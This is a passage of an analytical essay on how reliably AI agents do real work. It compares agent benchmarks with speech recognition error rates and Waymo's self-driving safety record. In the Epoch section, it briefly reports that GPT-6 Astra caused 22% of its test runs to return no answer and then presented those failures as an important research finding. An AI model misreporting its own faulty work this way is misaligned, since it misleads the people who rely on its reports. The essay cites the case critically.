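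The same 19% would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7, which is too little to explain the gap at that threshold. Faisal's figure for the best agents in November was a working week, about 18 times the 2 hours 15 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. The comparison is loose, since the week may describe another company's model and OpenAI counts a run as a success only if nobody stepped in. But a gap that large at 50% means that agents do fare worse on delegated research than on benchmark tasks of the same length. Impossible tasks may explain why the gap looks even bigger at 80%.

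Impossible tasks could also account for part of the flattening between March and October. They cap the success rate, and improving agents reach that cap first on short tasks, where they succeed most. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the October slope is 0.79 instead of 0.66, compared with 1.05 in March.

METR does not dispute that clean benchmarks overstate what agents can do. Naam says METR understands the problem and is working on it. As part of that work, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks in November, a day before Naam's article.

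### Work graded by hand

Epoch AI graded agents on a fixed set of its own jobs, such as designing charts and planning research, against the standard it expects of employees. This avoided both the classifier and the mix of delegated tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on the grading sheets. The two were also nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

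A month later, the index was no longer a good guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, which succeeded the earlier pair. These two again roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. If two models with about the same headline score can differ that much on real work, forecasts based on the headline trend could be far off.

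The shares are not success rates, because an agent can get the easier items right and miss the one that matters. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to reject that work even if everything else in it was right.

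If an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each of the ten items on a job's grading sheet, it completes the whole job about 1% of the time. At 82% per item, it does so 14% of the time, and at 93%, about half the time. A model could therefore improve a great deal while still failing nearly every job, then start passing many of them within a short period. The zero in the November results is consistent with either fast progress or none.

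Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart in one attempt most of the time, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed the task from its test. That is sensible for a test of what remains to be done, but removing tasks once agents master them holds the average score down, so it can stay flat even as agents improve.

### A lower level or a slower pace

If agents' horizons at work stayed shorter than on benchmarks by a constant ratio, the forecast would be delayed by a fixed amount. With horizons 33 times shorter, agents would reach any given task length five doublings later, or 18 months at the November 2026 pace. A ratio of 41 would add one month. Someone who knew the ratio could correct the benchmark forecast for it.

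If horizons grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay grows with every year of the forecast. OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% horizon doubles every five months, compared with 3.6 months on Faisal's benchmark trend. At those rates, benchmark horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and OpenAI's about fivefold, so the ratio between them would double. Changes in delegation could explain the difference, and the data cover only seven months. Still, a five-month doubling time is shorter than METR's original seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a stall in progress on real work.

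At the 80% reliability threshold, Naam found much slower growth from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations implied, and the curve through OpenAI's two length bands gives the same impression. A real lag in reliability would explain both observations, but so would impossible tasks and a changing mix of work, and the published figures are too coarse to separate the three.

OpenAI's trend is a weak basis for forecasting when agents will reach higher reliability. The odds of unassisted success on tasks of two to four hours multiplied by 2.9 between March and October. At that rate they would pass four to one (80%) in late summer 2027 and 99 to one (99%) in mid-2029. Extending the benchmark trend with either the half-life model or GPT-5's slope gives 99% on three-hour tasks between mid-2027 and early 2028, more than a year sooner. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's odds multiplied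 by 3.6, which would bring them to 99% in early 2029. Agents would then reach 99% on the longer tasks before the shorter ones, so at least one of OpenAI's two rates must change before that happens.

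## How did speech recognition errors fall?

Agents have been measured for only a few years, too short a time to show whether their last errors will disappear as fast as their first. Speech recognition has a much longer record. Since the 1990s, researchers have counted the words that programs get wrong in recorded telephone calls and compared them with human transcribers' errors.

### Counting wrong words

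The word error rate compares a program's transcript with a careful human one. It counts the words that the program replaced, dropped or added, and divides by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substituted + dropped + inserted) ÷ words spoken

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives three faulty transcripts of the sentence "I was at home": "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home". Each makes one error on the four spoken words, a word error rate of 25%, although the last reverses the meaning.

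The word error rate understates how often a program fails a user who needs whole sentences to be correct. At 5% errors per word, a 20-word sentence is entirely correct only 36% of the time (0.95^20), and at 1% it is correct 82% of the time. For 99% of such sentences to be correct, the program could get only one word in 2,000 wrong. As with an agent's steps, the calculation assumes independent errors, and more sentences would be correct if errors clustered.

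### Thirty years of telephone calls

The best-known test uses Switchboard, a collection of calls in which, according to Microsoft, strangers discuss topics such as sports and politics. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the same technology got fewer than 5% of words wrong in speech read aloud but more than 45% wrong on Switchboard. New ideas often helped very little. One method, which learned how people vary their pronunciation, cut the error rate from 46.4% to 45.3%, according to ISIP, a speech research institute.

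*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists later milestone error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000, and 15.2% for IBM in 2004. These systems used statistical models to score how well each slice of audio matched each speech sound, and IBM's 2004 result came at the height of that approach. In 2011, researchers showed that deep neural networks did the scoring much better. Several groups soon reached 12% to 14% with simpler systems, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015.

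The record error rate then fell every few months. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2% in September 2016 by combining several networks, the best of which scored 6.9% alone. Microsoft reached 5.8% that autumn, and IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1% that August. Four years later, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported 4.3% and described it as practically the limit of the benchmark.

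The last column of the table shows how long the error rate would take to halve at each period's average pace.

| Period | Word error rate | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.3 |
| 2000 to 2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 12 |
| 2004 to 2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 12 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 3.5 |
| 2017 to 2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 15 |

The early rows are approximate because the 1995 and 2004 figures come from different evaluations than the rest, but progress clearly came in jumps. The 2004 to 2015 row averages a period of no progress with a steep fall. If the error rate stayed at 15.2% until neural networks arrived in 2011, it then halved every 4.3 years, the same pace as in the late 1990s. Over the whole period, the error rate fell tenfold, from 43% to 4.3%, so gaining one nine of reliability took 26 years.

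### Whose error rate counts as human?

For years, researchers took the human error rate on conversational speech to be 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and could not find its source, so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent audio to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week the researchers added the test recordings without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong and Microsoft's system got 5.8% wrong, and the researchers announced that the system had reached human parity.

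IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was too high an estimate of the human error rate. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers work independently, listening to the audio three or four times, while a fourth checked their work. The checked transcripts had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and IBM took the best as the human standard. By that measure, neither company had reached parity. Microsoft announced human parity again when it got to 5.1%, as eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017) reported. Lowering the human rate by 0.8 points had postponed the date of parity by about ten months.

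On CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, the choice of human standard mattered far more. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3% of words wrong, and its 2016 system got 11.0% wrong. IBM's best transcriber got 6.8% wrong, mostly by leaving out fewer words. Tüske and colleagues matched that figure in 2021, so human parity on CallHome came in either 2016 or 2021, depending on which transcribers are the standard.

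The choice of threshold also changes how accurate an earlier forecast looks. In 2015, Saon and colleagues predicted that systems would reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, using the old estimate of a 4% human error rate. Systems reached the 5.1% standard in two years, but IBM's own system still had not reached 4% after six.

Some of the remaining errors came from how the systems were scored. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the human transcripts used as the answer key. Many of the problems came from a script that always expanded contractions, turning "I'm" into "I am", so one mistake could count twice. With the corrected key, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.4% to 2.7%. Not counting hesitations and responses such as "uh-huh" lowered it to 2.3%, so scoring had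 accounted for nearly half of the system's apparent errors.

Faria and colleagues also scored paid human transcription services against the corrected key. The two more careful services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's system. Two others had error rates of 12% to 13%, but their transcripts did not separate the speakers, which may have raised their scored error rates.

### What a nine costs in data

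Researchers often describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows with a scaling law:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the amount of training data, a sets the starting level, and b sets how steeply the error falls. The irreducible error, c, is the part that more data cannot lower.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained two kinds of speech model on up to 11,940 hours of audio. They counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, and found that b was 0.299 for both. If c is zero, cutting the error by a factor of k takes k^(1/b) times as much data. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data, and adding a nine takes about 2,200 times as much. If training data doubled every year, each nine would take about 11 years.

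*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) later estimated that cutting character error from 9.5% to 4% would take 33 times as much data. The paper's exponent of 0.291 gives only about 19 times, so such projections are rough even when the power law holds.

IBM's error rate on Switchboard fell from 8.0% in 2015 to 4.3% in 2021. Its 2015, 2017 and 2021 systems all trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, so more data was not the main source of the gains. With b at 0.299, the data would have had to grow eightfold to cut errors that much by itself. The 2017 Hestness paper found that better model designs lowered the whole curve of error against data without making it steeper. A new design would then give a single drop in error, which fits the jumps in the Switchboard record better than steady growth in data does.

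The irreducible term turns the curve into a plateau. The table starts from an error rate of 10%, with b at 0.299.

| Training data | Error with c = 0 | Error with c = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 times | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 times | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Early on, the two columns are close enough for noise to hide the difference. Later, each tenfold increase in data reduces the error rate by less, and with c at 2% the model never reaches a 1% error rate.

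IBM's results allow a rough estimate of c, the irreducible error, on Switchboard. Its best system trained on 300 hours had an error rate of 5.0%, and its best trained on 2,000 hours had 4.3%. Without an irreducible error, the larger data set should have brought the rate down to about 2.8%. A c of about 3.4% would explain the difference, and the scoring faults that Faria and colleagues corrected account for roughly two percentage points of that c. The estimate could be well off because it uses an exponent for characters to predict word errors, and because most of the extra audio came from a different collection.

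Error can also plateau because a model is too small. In the 2017 Hestness experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Larger models kept improving, and no real application in the study reached its irreducible error.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found better evidence that the data limits how far error can fall. They trained two model designs on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes, and the error of both approached the same value. However, they measured how well the models predicted the next moments of sound, and the link between that and word errors is untested.

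*OWLS* (2025) fitted word error rates to a power law with no irreducible error term. *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models* (2023) also used a power law across a 300-fold range of data, but warned that it would break down at some non-zero error. Both can be right if the errors they measured were still well above any floor.

### Away from the benchmark

Systems have kept improving since Switchboard stopped being a useful test. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) averages each of 86 systems' error rates over several sets of recordings. In March 2026 the best system had an error rate of 5.42% on English clips of up to 30 seconds, and the best on longer recordings had 7.32%. Harrington and colleagues report that the leading error rate was about 4.4% by November. If the test recordings stayed the same, the error rate was halving about every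 two years, faster than in any period in the Switchboard table, though this estimate covers only eight months.

Errors are much rarer on clean, read speech. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports an error rate 0.16 percentage points, or 11.9%, below the strongest rival's on a set of clear audiobook recordings. Those two figures imply an error rate of about 1.2%, or nearly two nines of accuracy. On spontaneous speech, the top leaderboard system still gets 5% to 12% of words wrong.

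Accents widen the gap further. Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, an open-source system with a 6.67% error rate on the March leaderboard, on five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The room was quiet and each speaker wore a microphone, but errors made up about 10% of the transcripts.

Most of these errors were substitutions, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning. The most worrying group, 26.5% of substitutions or about 16 per five-minute transcript, changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Such errors are hard for a human checker to catch. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

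An average error rate can also obscure differences between groups of speakers. In 2020, researchers tested five speech recognition systems on recordings of Black and white Americans and found average word error rates of 35% and 19%. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, which suggests it came from how the systems processed sound. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that, in a further test on samples averaging 15 seconds, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers. These nearly useless transcripts were more than ten times as common for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice as high.

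### What carries over to agents

The Switchboard record shows the risk of extending a recent trend. In 2000, a forecaster who projected the pace of the previous five years would have expected the error rate to reach 5.9%, the human rate Microsoft measured, in about 2007. In 2004, a forecaster who projected the slower pace since 2000 would have expected this in about 2020. Neither pace lasted, and Microsoft's system passed the human rate in 2016, nine years after the first forecast date and about four years before the second. Forecasts of 99% agent reliability depend on a doubling time measured over a similarly short period.

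The problem with the answer key also applies to agents. A scoring fault of two percentage points hardly mattered when speech recognition systems got 43% of words wrong, but by 2021 it accounted for nearly half of the measured errors. METR warns that a 99% horizon would be impossible to measure if 2% of tasks were faulty. If progress appeared to slow near 99%, the tasks would therefore need checking before the slowdown could be attributed to the agents.

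The speed at which speech recognition errors fell does not carry over to agents. The word error rate in the Switchboard table halved every 3.5 years at its fastest. On the half-life model, an agent's failure rate on short tasks halves every 3.6 months at the November 2026 pace. Speech recognition does not show whether agents can sustain that pace until they reach 99.9% reliability, but it gives no reason to expect another nine of reliability to take them decades.

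Irreducible errors may also have different causes in speech recognition and in agentic tasks. A speech recogniser has only the recording, so more training cannot recover an inaudible word. An agent can often run a test, look up a missing fact or ask the person who set the task. Some errors that seem irreducible when an agent must guess could therefore disappear when it can ask, although each question takes some of the human time that the agent was supposed to save.

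## What do self-driving cars show about rare failures?

Driving is a better guide than speech recognition to the success rates that demanding forecasts require. A self-driving car has to go thousands of miles between takeovers and millions between serious crashes, while the best speech recognisers still get several words in every hundred wrong. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, has drawn a lesson about AI agents from that work. The evidence comes from takeovers by test drivers, which California tracked for about a decade, and from crashes of driverless cars.

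### Counting takeovers in California

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their miles and disengagements every year. The legal definition of a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies therefore did not have to report a driver taking over just to park for lunch.

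Waymo, which was Google's self-driving project until 2016, has tested the most in recent years. The Robot Report lists the causes of its 63 disengagements in 2017. The car made an unwanted manoeuvre in 19 cases, misperceived its surroundings in 16, and wrongly predicted what another road user would do in 5. Faulty hardware caused 13 disengagements, faulty software caused 9, and somebody else's reckless behaviour caused only 1.

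The table covers six of Waymo's annual reports, each running from December to November. The first two figures come from The Robot Report, the third from Automotive Fleet, and the last from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The other two come from the rates Waymo reported, 0.033 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2020 and 0.126 in 2021.

| Report year | Miles per disengagement |
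|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

A nine here is a tenfold rise in the miles between disengagements. If the distance grows by a factor g each year, then

years per nine = 1 ÷ log₁₀(g)

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six figures gives growth of about 15% a year, or one more nine of reliability every 16 to 17 years. The points are so scattered that the 95% range runs from no improvement to one more nine every six years.

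The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on the final year included. Waymo's miles per disengagement grew by 56% a year between 2016 and 2020, a rate that adds a nine of reliability every five years. Including the 2021 report lowers average growth since 2016 to 9% a year, or a nine every 27 years. Waymo's disengagements had jumped from 21 to 292 while its test miles rose less than fourfold, and the company said it had introduced a new vehicle. Miles per disengagement have fallen at other companies too. Nuro, which makes self-driving technology for Uber, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

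### Why takeovers are a weak measure

The 2021 figure is poor evidence that Waymo's cars got almost four times worse in a year. The Robot Report notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" for the same reason. Companies also have an incentive to count fewer disengagements, since the DMV publishes the results and journalists rank them. A company whose test drivers take over at the first sign of trouble will look worse than one whose drivers wait.

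The route also matters, because the same car will need more help in the middle of San Francisco than in a quiet suburb. In 2025 Zoox, another robotaxi company, averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo, on about a third as many test miles. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported 12,221 miles per disengagement in 2019, slightly better than Waymo's 2018 figure. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The California DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit and never restored it. The department warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

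The biggest problem for forecasting the trend is that the rule covered only test driving. Once a company had a permit to carry paying passengers, its reports left out its commercial miles. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles in 2025, while the Assembly's paper puts Waymo's total California driving from 2023 to September 2025 at 61.5 million miles. As the most dependable driving moves into commercial service, new vehicles and unfamiliar roads can make up more of the remaining test miles. A company's reported results could therefore stay flat even if its cars improved every year. The state's total test miles also swing widely, falling from over nine million to 4.5 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and returning to above nine million a year later.

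Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies questioned the value of the data, but that no other standardised measure existed. California has now dropped that measure, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules in April. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and "immobilisations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to fetch it or drive it away. They must also report failures and immobilisations in commercial service, which the old rule left out. These measures should be more useful, but they can't be used to extend the old series.

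### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Crashes are a more meaningful measure of failure than takeovers, but the worst crashes are very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The 3/n rule for an AI agent's test runs works here too, with miles in place of runs. If every mile carries the same chance F of a death, the distance a car must cover without one, at 95% confidence, is

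n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ F

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

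Showing that a rate is below a limit is easier than measuring the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that a car causes injuries no more often than human drivers do.

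The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. If a company ships an update after 100 million miles, those miles count towards the new version only if that version is at least as safe as the old one. Similarly, an AI developer may release another model before a tester has run the 3,000 failure-free trials that would demonstrate 99.9% success.

### Crashes without a driver

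Waymo's driverless cars have now gone almost exactly as far as Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This does not settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, because the national rate covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Also, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so even a record with no deaths would be only barely distinguishable from luck. Waymo says it has too few miles for a test based on deaths alone.

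There is enough evidence on less severe crashes. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put error bars on counts of rare events, and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

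| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo avoids some kinds of crash much better than others. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of its injury crashes. Another 23 were secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision.

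If many rear-end and secondary crashes are other drivers hitting a Waymo, they set a floor on the crash rate that better driving by the car can only partly lower. Even if every other kind of crash disappeared and these stayed at their present rate, Waymo would still have 11% as many injury crashes as human drivers, just short of the 90% reduction that counts as one nine better. Gentler braking might prevent some rear-end crashes. Federal investigators looked into Cruise in 2023 after abrupt stops led to several rear-end collisions, and California's new rules call for tracking hard braking.

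The human benchmark is debatable. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% that researchers estimate go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction becomes 74%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. None of these objections is likely to explain a gap this large on city streets, but they limit what we can conclude about other roads.

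Waymo's successive results also give a rough idea of how fast it is improving. It reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and now reports 95% fewer. Both figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, so Waymo seems to have driven about 100 million more miles without another. Average human drivers would have had about 22 over that distance. Later police reports could still add to Waymo's total, because it doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the report. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82% at both distances, so the most common harmful crashes became no rarer relative to human drivers while the service was growing fast.

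### Driverless service in 2026

In March 2026 Waymo's cars were covering more than four million miles a week, enough to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months. Reaching 8.8 billion miles at that pace would take 42 years. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles filings with California's utilities regulator, shows 3.9 million trip requests in the state in the last quarter of 2025, up 40% from the previous quarter. Waymo had 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips, up from 6.2.

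Waymo's service had reached 15 American cities by November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV said such incursions kept happening despite earlier corrections. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market and had already halted them once in California that year.

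The Highway 101 incident adds nothing to the crash statistics, because nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It also shows how failures in a fleet can cluster, since every car runs similar software and a situation that one car can't handle is likely to stop others too. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymos stopped in the road across the city. Averaging failures per mile treats them as isolated accidents, but they are more like the tasks that an AI agent fails on every attempt.

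### Karpathy's march of nines

In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy recalled taking a flawless demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014 and thinking the product was close. But a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, Karpathy argued, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy said the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years at Tesla.

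That works out to 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, much faster than the 16 to 17 years from Waymo's disengagements. The comparison is imprecise, because Karpathy was estimating from memory and did not say what the nines measured. The number of nines depends heavily on which failures count and over what distance, so a claim about how many remain means little unless both are specified. In 2025, Waymo's test cars went 99.995% of miles without a disengagement, a little over four nines. Its driverless cars go 99.99993% of miles without an injury crash, more than six nines, while an average human driver manages more than five. In California, about 99.993% of Waymo's trips are free of collisions.

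Karpathy also expects agents to need about a decade before they can work like an employee or intern. The march of nines influenced that estimate, but Karpathy did not calculate the decade from it. Karpathy said agents still lack abilities such as learning continually from experience and using a computer well, and described the problems as solvable but difficult. On average, Karpathy said, "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition built up over about 15 years in the field.

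At Tesla's pace, ten years would add four to six nines of reliability. An agent that started out failing half the time would then fail between once in 20,000 attempts and once in two million. Hardly any office worker is that reliable. Getting from 50% to 99% would take only about three to four years, so a ten-year forecast makes sense only if agents must also gain abilities they lack, or if the standard is far above 99%.

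Agents have also improved faster since the interview than Tesla's pace would suggest. The best 50% time horizon rose from a little over two hours in autumn 2025 to about a working week by November 2026. Under the half-life model, this implies that agents gained more than one nine of reliability on short tasks in little over a year. That conclusion depends mostly on the model's assumptions, and OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work show slower progress.

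### Does equal work take equal time?

Even if every nine takes the same work, it takes the same time only if developers keep putting in the same effort each year. Suppose each nine needs two years' work at the starting level of effort, about the middle of Karpathy's range for Tesla. If effort grows by a factor g each year, the time to reach n nines is

years = ln(1 + 2n × ln g) ÷ ln g

| Nines gained | Constant effort | Effort grows 30% a year | Effort doubles every year |
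|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 4.0 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 6.0 years | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 10.0 years | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |

If effort doubles every year, the fifth nine takes about three months. So Karpathy's rule, taken literally, is optimistic for a field whose computing power and research staff are growing quickly and where agents now do part of the research.

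The rule that each nine takes equal work may be wrong, however. In the speech recognition experiments, each nine needed about 2,200 times as much training data as the one before. When the requirement multiplies like that, effort must also multiply to keep adding nines at a steady pace. Extrapolations of agents' time horizons follow the same pattern, because each nine needs a horizon about ten times as long and the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Each nine can therefore take about the same time even when it takes far more work than the last.

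Waymo's record does not show that a company adds nines of reliability faster as it grows. Its cars drove fewer miles between disengagements in 2025 than in 2020, and its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes did not change over its latest 100 million miles. Slow progress by the cars is only one possible explanation, because the disengagement measure is unreliable and the crash measure includes other drivers' mistakes. Carrying more passengers is also different from putting more effort into research.

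### How far does driving resemble office work?

Karpathy compared production software to self-driving because mistakes in both can do serious harm. One coding error can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel noted that people often attribute the slow progress of self-driving to how much harm failures can do. A human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and a coding agent that had to match that would be much harder to deploy. A hundred agents working around the clock at human speed would also do seven years of one person's work, about 14,000 hours, in six days. If they made errors at the same hourly rate as a careful programmer who makes one every seven years, they would make one about every week.

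Karpathy is right about code that goes live without a check, but in much office work, errors can be caught before they do harm. An agent can run its code in a test environment, and a colleague can reject a bad draft, whereas a car can't undo a collision. For that work, the relevant failure rate is the rate of uncaught errors, which can be much lower than the agent's own error rate.

Patel also relayed the objection that language models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving developers had to build from scratch. Karpathy was unsure how much of this the models provide, because they are still fallible and have many gaps, and he pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Waymo's trouble on freeways supports his caution, since its cars repeatedly made errors at roadworks there despite years of experience on city streets. An agent that reaches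 99% reliability on bug reports may have to build up its reliability again on invoices or contracts.

Karpathy conceded that software is easier to deploy, since "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. A developer can give a better model to every customer at once, while Waymo has to build and maintain cars, test them in each new city and obtain permits. Some of the 12 years between Karpathy's ride and service in 15 cities therefore went into putting cars on the road, a delay that would not apply to agents. Both cars and agents still face legal issues, insurance issues and public resistance. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and Karpathy expects agents to meet some equivalent.

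### Help from people out of sight

When one of Waymo's driverless cars meets something unusual, it can contact a remote worker, who supplies information or helps it choose a way through. Karpathy, who acknowledged not knowing the details of Waymo's system, said of the human driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". Waymo says this help is occasional and is part of the reason the service could grow safely. It also says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice.

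This kind of help lowers the reliability a car needs before a company can deploy it. Suppose a car needed advice once every 1,000 miles. A fleet covering four million miles a week would make 4,000 requests, and answering them at three minutes each would take about five full-time workers. A system that gets stuck once every 1,000 miles could therefore run a national taxi service, provided it detects that it is stuck and can wait safely for an answer. The dangerous failures are those the car does not detect, such as mistaking a closed construction lane for an open one.

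"Driverless" is as ambiguous as "autonomous", because both self-driving cars and AI agents can get help from people. Waymo's crash record measures the cars and their human helpers together, and many of the longer successes in OpenAI's data also included human intervention. California's April rules set licensing and training standards for remote workers. The state's immobilisation reports will cover cars that somebody had to fetch or drive remotely, but not cars that receive advice and then carry on by themselves.

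## What success rate does a task need?

The success rate an agent needs, in driving or office work, depends on whether anyone catches its failures and how much damage an uncaught failure does. For example, a self-driving car that can stop and ask a remote worker for help can have a lower success rate than one that must handle everything alone.

### The break-even rate

Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, c the cost of running the agent, v the cost of checking its result, and L the loss when a failure goes unnoticed. The agent succeeds a fraction p of the time.

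Suppose a checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch. Handing the task over costs c + v every time, plus H whenever the agent fails. That is cheaper than using a person from the start when

p > (c + v) ÷ H

If the agent costs 5% as much as the person and checking costs 10%, the agent needs to succeed only 15% of the time.

Without checking, nobody pays v or redoes the work, but every failure costs L. Handing over then pays when

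p > 1 − (H − c) ÷ L

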